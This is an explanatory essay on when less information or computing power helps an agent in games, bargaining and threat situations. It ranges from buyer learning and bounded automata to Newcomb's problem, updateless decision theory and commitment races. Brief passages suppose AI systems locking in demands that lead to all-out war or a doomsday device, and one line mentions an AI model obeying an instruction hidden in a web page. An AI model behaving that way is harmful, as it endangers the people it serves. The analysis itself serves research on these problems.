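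*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of market as an example and proves a much more general result. In almost any game, some small change to what the players can observe would give a player more information and a lower expected payoff. The proof allows every possible small change, including ones nobody could make in practice, so it doesn't show that a player is likely to come across harmful information.

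Economists have found this effect in some ordinary settings. *The value of ignorance* (1998) studies an agent who can gather private information before being offered a contract. With two possible states of the world, the agent gains from having some chance of staying uninformed. In equilibrium, the agent is never perfectly informed, even if a little more information would cost nothing.

A seller of information can profit from the fact that information sometimes leaves players worse off. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) gives an example in which a seller knows which of two firms will succeed and can inform two investors who are playing a game with each other. The seller can earn at most 0.25 by selling them everything at once, but can earn more by first giving some of the information away. Giving it away raises the seller's earnings only if the free information leaves the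 investors worse off on average, which makes them willing to pay more for the rest.

### A buyer who learns less about a product

In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) ask how much a buyer should learn about a product when a single seller sets the price. The buyer's value for the product lies between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is zero. The seller knows how much the buyer can find out but not what the buyer learned. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts if the product seems worth at least that much.

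Suppose a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the buyer knows the exact value, the seller charges 0.5 and makes a sale half the time. If the buyer knows only the range, they expect the product to be worth 0.5 on average, so the seller charges 0.5 and the buyer gains nothing on average.

An intermediate amount of information can be better for the buyer. Suppose a test tells the buyer only whether the value is above 0.62. After a bad result the buyer expects the product to be worth 0.31, and after a good one 0.81. The seller can charge 0.31 and always sell, or charge 0.81 and sell 38 percent of the time, for average revenue of about 0.308. The seller therefore charges 0.31, and the buyer gains 0.19 on average.

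Roesler and Szentes find the best possible information for the buyer. It spreads the buyer's estimates between about 0.20 and 0.87 so that every price in this range brings the seller the same average revenue. In their solution, the seller charges the lowest of these prices:

| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
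| Whether the value is above 0.62 | 0.31 | 100% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| The best partial information | 0.20 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The exact value | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The buyer therefore does more than twice as well with the best partial information as with full information. Only about a quarter of the gain comes at the seller's expense. The rest comes from sales that wouldn't have happened at a price of 0.5. With the best partial information, the buyer accepts the price whatever the signal, and sometimes pays more than the product is worth, so the information helps the buyer only by leading the seller to charge less.

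This works only if the seller knows how little the buyer has learned. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) changes the model so that the buyer learns in private and each piece of information has a small cost. The price can no longer be 0.20 for certain, because the buyer would accept it without learning anything, and the seller would then do better to charge 0.5. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the price approaches about 0.715 and the buyer's payoff approaches 0.04. The buyer ends up with the same pattern of estimates as in the best case above, but less than a seventh of the payoff. A buyer who already had full information would get 0.125, about three times as much.

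### Players who cannot count the rounds

A limit on computation can have similar effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happened earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium, two players with unlimited ability always defect and earn 100 each, although they would have earned 300 each by cooperating throughout.

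The argument begins with the last round, so it may fail for players who can't tell which round is last. Economists often represent such players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. The strategy tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs only two states.

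Against tit for tat, a player earns 2 more by defecting only in round 100 than by always cooperating. Defecting in an earlier round also gains 2, but returning to cooperation in the next round loses 3. A player can therefore beat steady cooperation only by defecting in the last round and at most once before that. A machine needs 50 states to do this. With 50, it can defect in rounds 49 and 100 and earn 301, and with 100, it can defect in the last round alone and earn 302. If both players know that neither machine has more than 49 states, tit for tat is an equilibrium of the 100-round game, and each earns 300.

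The economist Abraham Neyman proved a more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). He states the conditions in a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Let *T* be the number of rounds and *k* any positive whole number. If *T* is large enough, and each machine may have a number of states between

*T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*

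then there is an equilibrium in which the players' average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of what they would get by always cooperating. The players may have to choose their machines at random.

With *k* = 10 and 100 rounds, the upper limit is 10²⁰ states, far more than a machine needs to count to 100. In such cases, the equilibrium has to use up the players' memory with something other than counting, such as a long sequence of moves they must remember. But the theorem gives no minimum value for *T*, so it guarantees nothing for a game of exactly 100 rounds. The limits also stop helping if both machines can be exponentially large in the number of rounds. Neyman notes that the equilibria are then the same as for unlimited players, who always defect.

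In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), Halpern and Pass let players use as much memory as they want but subtract from their payoff for each bit. They count tit for tat as needing no memory because it only responds to the opponent's last move. Counting to 100 takes seven bits and could gain a player 2 points, so a player has no reason to count if each bit subtracts more than about 0.29 points. If each bit subtracts 0.1 points, counting stops being worthwhile only when the game lasts more than about a million rounds. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), they point out that tit for tat also does very well in tournaments between computer programs, although under the standard theory players should always defect.

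These results matter more to a single agent because they don't always require both players to be limited. Neyman shows in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata* that cooperation can survive in long games when only one of the two machines has a suitable limit. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an equilibrium in which using memory lowers only one player's payoff. That player uses tit for tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Over 100 rounds, the limited player scores 297 and the unlimited one 302. The limited player's score is almost three times what it would be if neither had a limit. This equilibrium holds as long as counting the rounds would lower the limited player's payoff by more than 3, the amount it could gain by defecting in the last two rounds.

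In some economists' models, limits on the players lead to less cooperation. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a game with infinitely many rounds, in which unlimited players can already sustain cooperation. His players choose machines to play for them, and care first about their average payoff and then about having as few machine states as possible. If both machines play tit for tat, neither ever enters the state that punishes a defection, so each player would drop that state. The other player could then defect without being punished. Rubinstein proved that full cooperation can't be a solution under these assumptions if each machine must also remain the best choice in every round.

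Halpern and Pass reach a different conclusion partly because, on their measure of complexity, a player saves nothing by giving up the ability to punish. Rubinstein's result also shows that removing an ability just because it is idle can be dangerous. The ability to retaliate may be the reason others cooperate, even if it is never used. A player that expects its partner to notice the loss of this ability should keep it.

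All the successful examples so far involve an outcome that both sides want to avoid, such as a crash, a lost sale or endless defection. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player can't gain by visibly giving up strategies. Neyman's survey gives the example of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that a machine larger than its opponent by a roughly exponential factor can eventually win every round.

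### Ignorance in bargaining experiments

Conrads and Irlenbusch tested Schelling's idea with 592 participants at a laboratory in Cologne. In each pair, a proposer offered one of two ways to divide some money. The responder could accept or reject the offer, and both got nothing if the responder rejected it. Option A paid the proposer €6 and option B paid €4. A random draw decided whether the responder's interests conflicted with the proposer's:

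| | Proposer receives | Responder receives if interests conflict | Responder receives if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | €6 | €1 | €5 |
| Option B | €4 | €5 | €1 |

The responder always knew the result of the draw. In some versions of the experiment, the researchers decided whether the proposer would know it too. In others, the proposer could choose to find out for free. Each person played only once. When interests conflicted, these shares of responders were willing to accept option A:

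| What the responder knew about the proposer | Accepted option A |
|---|---|
| The researchers had told the proposer the result | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The researchers had kept the proposer ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The proposer had chosen to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| The proposer had chosen not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |

Responders were therefore more forgiving of ignorant proposers, but the groups were small and neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. Proposers earned €5.69 on average when the researchers kept them ignorant and €5.19 when the researchers informed them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Part of this difference arose because ignorant proposers nearly always offered option A, while many informed proposers chose the fairer option B when interests conflicted.

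In another version, a proposer's attempt to become informed failed half the time, so a responder facing an ignorant proposer couldn't tell whether the ignorance was deliberate. Option A was accepted by 21 of 31 responders (68 percent) when the proposer was ignorant, compared with 8 of 20 (40 percent) when the proposer was informed. Conrads and Irlenbusch concluded that people can use ignorance strategically, especially when others aren't sure it was intentional.

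The acceptance rates suggest that proposers gained little or nothing by choosing ignorance when interests conflicted. A proposer who had chosen not to find out could expect €3.50 from offering option A, which paid €6 and was accepted 58 percent of the time. An informed proposer could offer option B and be sure of €4, because every responder accepted it. When the ignorance might have been accidental, the expected payoff from option A was still only about €4.06. Ignorance gave proposers a large advantage only when the researchers imposed it, which raised that expected payoff to about €5.63.

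Ignorance helped the proposer in this experiment for a different reason than in Chicken or Osborne's game. People judge intentions, and an ignorant proposer seems less selfish. A responder who cared only about money would accept €1 from anyone, so the proposer's ignorance would make no difference. An agent therefore couldn't expect the same benefit when dealing with others who ignore intentions.

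About 24 percent of proposers chose to remain ignorant when responders would know whether the proposer was informed. When responders wouldn't know, 4 of 32 (12.5 percent) did. Conrads explains in his dissertation that this second version was meant to separate the wish to influence others from the wish to protect one's self-image. The drop suggests that some proposers stayed ignorant to affect the responder, although four people are too few to say much about those who had other reasons.

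Conrads and Irlenbusch also review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In a 1960 study by Siegel and Fouraker, sellers who knew only their own payoffs tended to do better than buyers who knew both sides', perhaps because the sellers had higher expectations and held out longer. The difference was not statistically significant. Roth and Murnighan found in 1982 that people made lower offers to partners who didn't know how much money there was to share. There, the informed side could exploit the partner's ignorance without conceding anything.

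An experiment by Poulsen and Roos (2010) is closer to Chicken. Two players had to divide a sum of money, and one could choose whether to see the other's demand before responding. The player making the demand knew the responder's choice. A responder who sees a demand for €9 out of €10 does best to settle for €1, which encourages the other player to demand €9. Over repeated rounds, more responders chose not to look, and the divisions became more equal.

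### Could a contract do the same?

A player who needs to convince others may be able to restrict its actions instead of its mind. In Osborne's game, the manager could sign a contract to pay a penalty of more than 1 for choosing a side deal. The investor would then invest, and the manager would earn 2 while knowing everything. The players in the 100-round game could agree to pay a penalty of more than 2 for every defection, and would each earn 300 without giving up any memory.

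Wheeler gives the example of a used-car dealer who knows which cars are bad, so customers may refuse to pay a good price for any of them. Making the dealer as ignorant as the customers would solve the problem. A warranty would also solve it, and the dealer could still use the knowledge for other purposes, such as deciding which cars to repair.

Restricting actions can be more profitable than restricting knowledge. Suppose the buyer in Roesler and Szentes's model knows the product's exact value and can make a binding promise to refuse any price above 0.01. The seller then does best to charge 0.01, and the buyer gains about 0.49, compared with 0.30 from the best partial information. In Chicken, a driver could lock the steering wheel and keep watching the road. If the other car's steering had a 5 percent chance of failing, a device that unlocked the wheel only in that case would raise the driver's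 expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.90.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) studies a responder who is sometimes uninformed about a proposal. If the responder would otherwise accept or refuse proposals at random when uninformed, committing to refuse them all makes the responder better off, because the proposer then has more reason to make moderate proposals. Ignorance produces this benefit only when combined with a credible commitment.

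These alternatives work only if someone can enforce them. A court must be able to tell which project the manager chose. A buyer who has promised to refuse any price above 0.01 will be tempted to accept a price of 0.2 for something worth 0.7. Partial ignorance has an advantage here, because a buyer who really has only a rough estimate will want to accept exactly the prices the seller expects.

But staying ignorant also requires a commitment. Once the seller has set a price of 0.20, the buyer could gain about 0.02 on average by finding out whether the product is worth less than that. If the seller expects the buyer to look, the price will rise to 0.5. So a player has to compare how hard it is to prove that it can't find something out with how hard it is to prove that it can't act on what it knows. Ignorance is the better choice when others can check what a player has access to but can't observe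 or punish what the player does. For example, a manager might be able to hide a side deal but also be able to show that the relevant file is locked away.

Even then, the limit usually doesn't have to last long. The driver needs to be blind only for one encounter, the buyer until the sale is over, and the manager until the project has been chosen. In the repeated game, the players' inability to count has to last only until the last round. A player would have to destroy an ability permanently only if others couldn't verify a temporary restriction.

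## What changes when agents can predict each other's reasoning?

When others can work out how an agent will reason, for instance by reading its source code, they can take its limits into account without being shown them. In Chicken, by contrast, a blindfold works only if the other driver notices it. Others can also take the agent's strengths into account, so its ability to predict them can become a disadvantage if they know it will respond to what it predicts.

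*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, but knows that the agent predicts well and will make its best reply. The human therefore writes 9, and the agent, foreseeing this, writes 1.

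Weaker players usually gain in a different way. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes a version of Chicken in which one player's computer is too weak to do a task, so the other player has to do it. The human in Slepnev's game could write any number, and gains because the agent responds to the human's choice while the human doesn't respond to the agent's.

The agent could do better and still keep its simulator. If the human knew that the agent would write 5 whatever the simulation showed, the human would do best to write 5 too. The agent loses because it always predicts the human's number and then makes the best reply.

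### An agent that simulates its predictor

The AI researcher Gary Drescher found a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. In his version, the predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail. It relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor completely. The problem then unfolds as follows:

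1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The agent is now certain of the prediction, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed, whichever choice it considers.
3. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor knows that the agent will simulate it and reason in this way, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

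The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent receives $1,000.

A weaker agent with the same decision theory couldn't simulate the predictor, so it would remain uncertain about the prediction and could treat its choice as linked to it. It would then take only the opaque box, and the predictor would foresee this and fill the box. The stronger agent would therefore gain $999,000 by losing its simulator, provided the predictor knew about the loss. Losing the simulator wouldn't help a causal agent, because it takes both boxes anyway.

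An agent that simulates the predictor learns what is in the opaque box by thinking alone. This has the same effect as looking inside the box, which an evidential agent would pay to avoid.

### A model in which both sides search for proofs

Slepnev and others modeled Drescher's problem mathematically. The agent and the predictor are both programs that search for proofs. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its choices leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It makes the first choice for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box only if it proves that the agent will take one box.

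One program reasons from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger. ZFC can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true. Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself or about ZFC. The result depends on which program has which axioms, and on how long a proof each can search for:

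| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's axioms | ZFC | Peano arithmetic |
| Proofs the agent can search | Up to a fixed length | Any length |
| Predictor's axioms | Peano arithmetic | ZFC |
| Proofs the predictor can search | Any length | Up to a fixed length |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

In the successful case, the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power. The agent can't follow the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right. The agent can prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable, so if the predictor proves that the agent takes one box, the agent takes one box. If the agent takes one box, the predictor can prove it by tracing the agent's program. The agent can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either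 choice leads to more, so it takes one box.

In the failing case, the agent has more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms. It can trace the predictor's program to the end. If the box were full, the agent would prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and would take both. If the box is empty, the best outcome it can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it again takes both. The predictor can prove that the agent takes both boxes either way without running the agent's whole search, so it leaves the box empty.

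Stronger axioms alone wouldn't get the failing agent to take only one box. One defence of the agent is that it may be right to take both, because it has no proof that the predictor reasons reliably. But even if it could trace the predictor's whole program, a full box would lead it to find the proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 first, so no reliable predictor could fill the box. The agent acts on the best outcome it can prove, and with enough computing power this rule prevents it from being an agent that takes only one box.

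### Choosing a policy before learning

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is an attempt to avoid such losses without giving up any ability. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they give the agent $1,000, but only if they predict that it would have paid after heads. An agent that has already seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of

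½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450

and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An updateless agent pays after heads, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed.

Soares and Fallenstein explain that such an agent compares policies instead of single actions. A policy, like a plan in Ahmed and Salow's Conditionality principle, specifies a response to each possible observation. The agent can therefore still use information in the ordinary way whenever that is best.

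The second part of the theory concerns other programs that run or predict the agent's reasoning. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives 0. A causal agent that expects its copy to cooperate with probability *p* calculates that cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and both receive 1. An updateless agent treats its choice as the output of a program that both agents are running, so either both cooperate or both defect. It therefore cooperates and receives 2.

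But choosing a policy before making observations doesn't solve Drescher's problem, because the agent learns the prediction by calculating it. The agent would also have to choose its policy before running the simulation, for example by deciding to take one box whatever the simulation shows.

The same difficulty arises if the coin example uses the parity of the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin flip. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit should adopt the policy of paying, which it still estimates is worth $450. An agent that has calculated the digit and knows it is on the losing side would refuse. An agent that expects to play therefore has a reason not to calculate the digit until it has settled on a policy. If it also expects a quiz question about the digit, it could plan to calculate the answer for the quiz and then erase it.

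### Racing to commit

The agent must do some thinking to choose a policy, and that thinking may reveal what others will do. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can push agents to commit too soon. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats.

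If such an agent learns that another has made a commitment, it will adapt to that commitment. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, and wants the other to learn of its commitment in time to adapt. Kokotajlo points out that an agent "moves first" if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of who commits earlier by the clock. An agent can learn of another's commitment by reasoning about the other agent, so one that thinks less about others may commit earlier in this sense.

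Slepnev's number game shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that both players can now predict each other, and that each can either commit to writing 9 before making any prediction or wait and think. A player that waits will write 1 if the other has committed. If both wait, they agree to write 5 each. If both commit, they receive nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the other player waits. Committing has an expected value of 9*q*, while waiting has an expected value of

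5*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*)

so committing is better whenever *q* is above 20 percent. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to wait or commit, each expects 4.5 from committing and 3 from waiting. Both therefore commit and receive nothing.

Knowing the odds better doesn't remove the problem. In the equilibrium where both players follow the same strategy, each commits 80 percent of the time and earns $1.80 on average, although each would get $5 if both waited. In 64 percent of games, both commit and get nothing.

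Even agents that mean to be fair can end up in conflict this way. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They define fairness differently, and when they meet years later, they fight an all-out war. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the two sides' gains multiplied together. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained.

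These two rules can give different answers even in simple cases. Suppose two agents are dividing a resource. The first agent's utility is proportional to its share, and the second's is proportional to the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first agent about 67 percent and the second about 33 percent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 62 and 38 percent. If each agent insists on the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 105 percent of the resource.

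Kokotajlo says the problem is possible, but he isn't certain it is a big one. Committing first also gives no advantage in zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, so a race is a danger mainly when both sides want to avoid conflict but disagree about who should give way.

### Does an updateless agent still have a reason to stay ignorant?

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that updateless agents can get caught in commitment races too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop the ideas behind updateless decision theory, replied to the post that such an agent should "never need to remain ignorant of anything", because it can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. He allows an exception only when another agent punishes it simply for having learned something.

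Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn new information, but says it is hard to decide whether its actions should depend on that information. If they do, the agent can avoid a crash with someone who won't give way, but others may exploit its willingness to give way. Which is better depends on what the agent believes about others when it chooses its policy, so there is no general rule. Agents that start with different beliefs may choose policies that conflict.

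Yudkowsky's reply works once an agent has a good policy. In the number game, an agent that has decided to write 5 can safely run its simulation afterwards. But suppose it runs the simulation before choosing a policy and sees that the human will write 9. Every policy that answers 9 with a number above 1 now seems to leave it with nothing. To do better, it must disregard what it has learned and ask which policy it would have chosen without it. If it can't do this reliably, it has a reason to delay the simulation.

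So updatelessness removes an agent's reason to stay ignorant only after it has chosen its policy. The earlier it chooses, the less it knows about the situations it will face. An agent that chose after three seconds of thought might adopt a terrible policy and keep following it even after learning why it was wrong.

One commenter on Soto's post suggests a compromise in which the agent ignores observations when choosing its policy but always takes account of its own calculations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepts that this rule sometimes loses value, as it would in the version of the coin game that uses a digit of π. The rule would also leave Drescher's problem unsolved, since the agent learns the prediction through calculation. Soto adds that other agents might not follow the rule and could exploit those that did.

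He also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem by itself. A sufficiently capable program can beat any human at Go, but making it smarter doesn't help it beat an equally capable copy. Similarly, as all agents become more intelligent, they may find better ways to cooperate and better ways to get a larger share for themselves. Which would improve faster is an open question.

### Refusing just often enough

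An agent that predicts an unfair demand need not always give in to it. Yudkowsky has proposed that the agent should accept such a demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose the agent in the number game considers $5 each to be fair. If it predicts that the human will write 9, it writes 1 with a probability slightly below 5/9, and otherwise writes 5, so that both receive nothing. The human then expects slightly less than $5 from writing 9 but would be sure of $5 by writing 5, so a human who knows about this policy has no reason to write 9.

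The policy also limits the damage from honest disagreement about what is fair. If the other player thinks $6 is its fair share, the agent accepts that split slightly less than five-sixths of the time, so the two fail to agree about a sixth of the time instead of always.

But this policy works only if the other player can foresee the refusals and responds to them. If the other player had already committed to 9 without considering how the agent would react, the agent would gain nothing in that game by refusing, and would give up its remaining dollar about 44 percent of the time. The policy makes sense if it discourages enough other players from making such commitments.

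### Is there really a race?

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent agents would not need to hurry, because each only has to choose its commitment before it reads or simulates the other's. Two agents could think for as long as they liked without simulating each other, then commit to modest demands that were likely to be compatible. They would still have to limit what they knew, but only about each other and only until they had committed.

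The post also suggests making punishments gradual, so that a small conflict doesn't turn into a disaster. In its example, two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 51 percent. Each destroys anything above 49 percent that the other takes, and a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each agent's final share *x* satisfies

*x* = 49 − ½ × (51 − *x*)

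so each ends up with 47 percent. Under the same rule, larger demands would be much more damaging. If both committed to 60 percent, each would end up with only 20.

Four days after publishing the post, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment: it will give way to any opponent that committed without knowing about the exception. This helps the agent when it meets such an opponent, and it can't encourage anyone to become one, because the exception excludes opponents that knew about it. But if many agents add this exception, those that commit before thinking about how others will respond will do best, and the race could begin again.

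The author still thought that gradual punishments might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating. Another commenter argued that refusing to give way could discourage agents from turning themselves into rigid opponents, even if an agent that has already done so can no longer respond. The author found this plausible but was less sure than before that the races would end fairly. The post therefore shows that superintelligent agents may have more time to think than the idea of a race suggests, but not that they could easily avoid the problem.

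### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

Another approach accepts that agents may make incompatible commitments and tries to limit the harm when they do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If neither can verify the other's commitment in time, both demands may become permanent. Making the demands revocable might not help, because each AI could fear that the other would exploit its willingness to back down.

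A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents negotiate that makes them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. Usually, they make the same demands as before but agree on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two agents disagree about what values to give a successor. One demands half the influence and the other demands 80 percent, and their original plans would lead one of them to set off a doomsday device. Under the improved plans, they still make the same demands and fight for control, but neither uses the device.

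The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither has to lower its demands. This gives the approach an advantage over proposals that rely on a shared idea of fairness. But agents might increase their demands if they know conflict will be less harmful.

Suppose the players in the number game arrange to receive 50 cents each, instead of nothing, if they both commit to 9. If they kept committing 80 percent of the time, each player's expected payoff would rise from $1.80 to $2.12. But committing is now less risky, so in the new equilibrium each player commits about 89 percent of the time. Each player's expected payoff falls to about $1.44, which leaves both worse off than before the arrangement.

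The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and says an agent will accept such an arrangement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. How to guarantee this is still an open question. It is also unclear when the agents must adopt the arrangement, since an early commitment might rule it out. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on.

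Safe Pareto improvements therefore leave the incentive to commit early in place, but they reduce the harm from committing with too little thought, provided the agents have thought enough to adopt them before committing.

### Computing power or the decision procedure?

The decision procedure is mainly at fault. In the number game, an agent with a perfect simulator does badly if it always makes its best reply, but does well if it sometimes refuses an unfair demand. In Drescher's problem, an agent does well if it decides before running the simulation to take one box and the predictor can foresee this. More computing power hurts the agent in these cases because it provides a fact that the decision procedure uses badly.

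Some procedures go wrong however much computing power they have. *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* discusses an idealised agent that wants money but may take $5 when it could have $10. In ordinary logic, a false statement implies anything, so once the agent has proved that it won't take the $10, it can also prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. A faster computer wouldn't help this agent, because it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It needs a better way to reason about actions that it won't take.

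No one has found a procedure that handles all these problems. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that updateless decision theory still lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a program produced a different output from the one it actually produces. They also show that an agent able to rewrite itself wouldn't necessarily repair a bad procedure. A causal agent about to face a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma would rewrite itself to cooperate if it could do so before the copying. After the copying, it would see no link between its choice and its copy's, so it would leave its procedure unchanged. For the same reason, it wouldn't protect itself against someone who had already obtained its original code and was using it to predict its actions.

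An agent that knows its procedure has such a fault and can't fix it may do better to avoid simulating others until it has settled its policy. This temporarily limits the information it takes in but lets it keep its computing power. It would have to give up computing power only if others could see how much it had but couldn't tell what policy it would follow. For example, Drescher's predictor might know that an agent could simulate it but be unable to verify that the agent would ignore the result. The agent would then get the $1,000,000 only by visibly removing its ability to run the simulation.

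## Does less cognition protect an agent from threats and manipulation?

An agent that can't receive or understand a threat is safer from it, if the potential threatener knows this beforehand. Less cognition is a weaker defence against other kinds of exploitation. A threat works on an agent that correctly understands what will happen if it refuses. A persuader instead chooses which true facts the agent learns. Other attacks exploit faulty processing, as when an agent accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose money, or an AI model obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Better reasoning might stop attacks on faulty processing, but it can make an agent easier to threaten.

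### Threats that never arrive

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, analysed threats that would hurt both sides if carried out, such as bumping a car that won't give way. Carrying out such a threat brings no gain, so the person making it must commit to it in advance and hope never to have to follow through. The threat is useless if the victim doesn't hear it. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom without reaching the family. Schelling even suggested a law, perhaps impractical, to confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives at once, so that kidnappers would have nobody to bargain with.

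Suppose a blackmailer can demand 4 from an agent and commit to a punishment that would take 10 from the agent and 1 from the blackmailer. An agent that receives the demand will pay, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. If the demand gets through with probability *p*, and the blackmailer has to commit before knowing whether it did, the blackmailer expects

4*p* − (1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is above 20 percent. The agent's results are:

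| Chance that the demand gets through | Does the blackmailer commit? | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | −4 |
| 50% | Yes | −7 |
| 25% | Yes | −8.5 |
| 10% | No | 0 |

An agent that misses half its messages is worse off than one that receives them all. An agent benefits from missing messages only when it misses so many that blackmail stops being profitable.

The blackmailer must also know about the agent's limit before committing to the threat. Schelling warns that it "does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when a messenger arrives with a threat that the other side has already committed to. If the agent never receives demands but the blackmailer doesn't realise this, the agent loses 10. The agent does better by being unreachable only if fewer than 40 percent of blackmailers are unaware that it is.

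A limit on cognition can be narrow and still protect an agent from a threat. Schelling describes two countries negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, where one side could get a better deal by threatening a punitive tariff on something else. If the other side's representatives have no authority even to consider other goods, the first side has to save the threat for another occasion. The representatives can still think just as well about cheese and cars.

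### Parfit's drug

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a robber who breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless he gets the gold within five minutes, and the police can't arrive for at least fifteen. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the family to stop them from identifying his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he means it.

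The man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, the man cries out in agony and asks him to continue. Nothing the robber does can now make the man open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill the family, since a man in this state seems unlikely to write down his license plate number.

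Pretending to be mad would probably fail here, because a sane man under torture might open the safe. The drug therefore protects him in a way that staying sane and hiding it could not. Its effect is also temporary. The man might hurt himself or his children before it wears off, but Parfit thinks this risk is small because he has no gun.

The drug works even though the man takes it after hearing the threat, which seems to conflict with Schelling's warning about timing. It works because Parfit's robber can still change his mind. If the robber had bound himself to shoot, he would do so whether or not the man was sane, and the drug would only prevent the man from giving in.

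A time lock on the safe could have given similar protection without affecting the man's mind. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, and trucks with signs saying the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks. These devices need to be in place, and preferably visible, before a robber arrives. A loss of reason is useful mainly to someone who has no such device and whose attacker can still be discouraged.

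### Ignoring threats on principle

Parfit separates threats from warnings. If someone says they will do something unless you obey, they are making a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both of you, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. An agent that ignored threats but listened to warnings would have much of the protection of Parfit's drug without becoming irrational.

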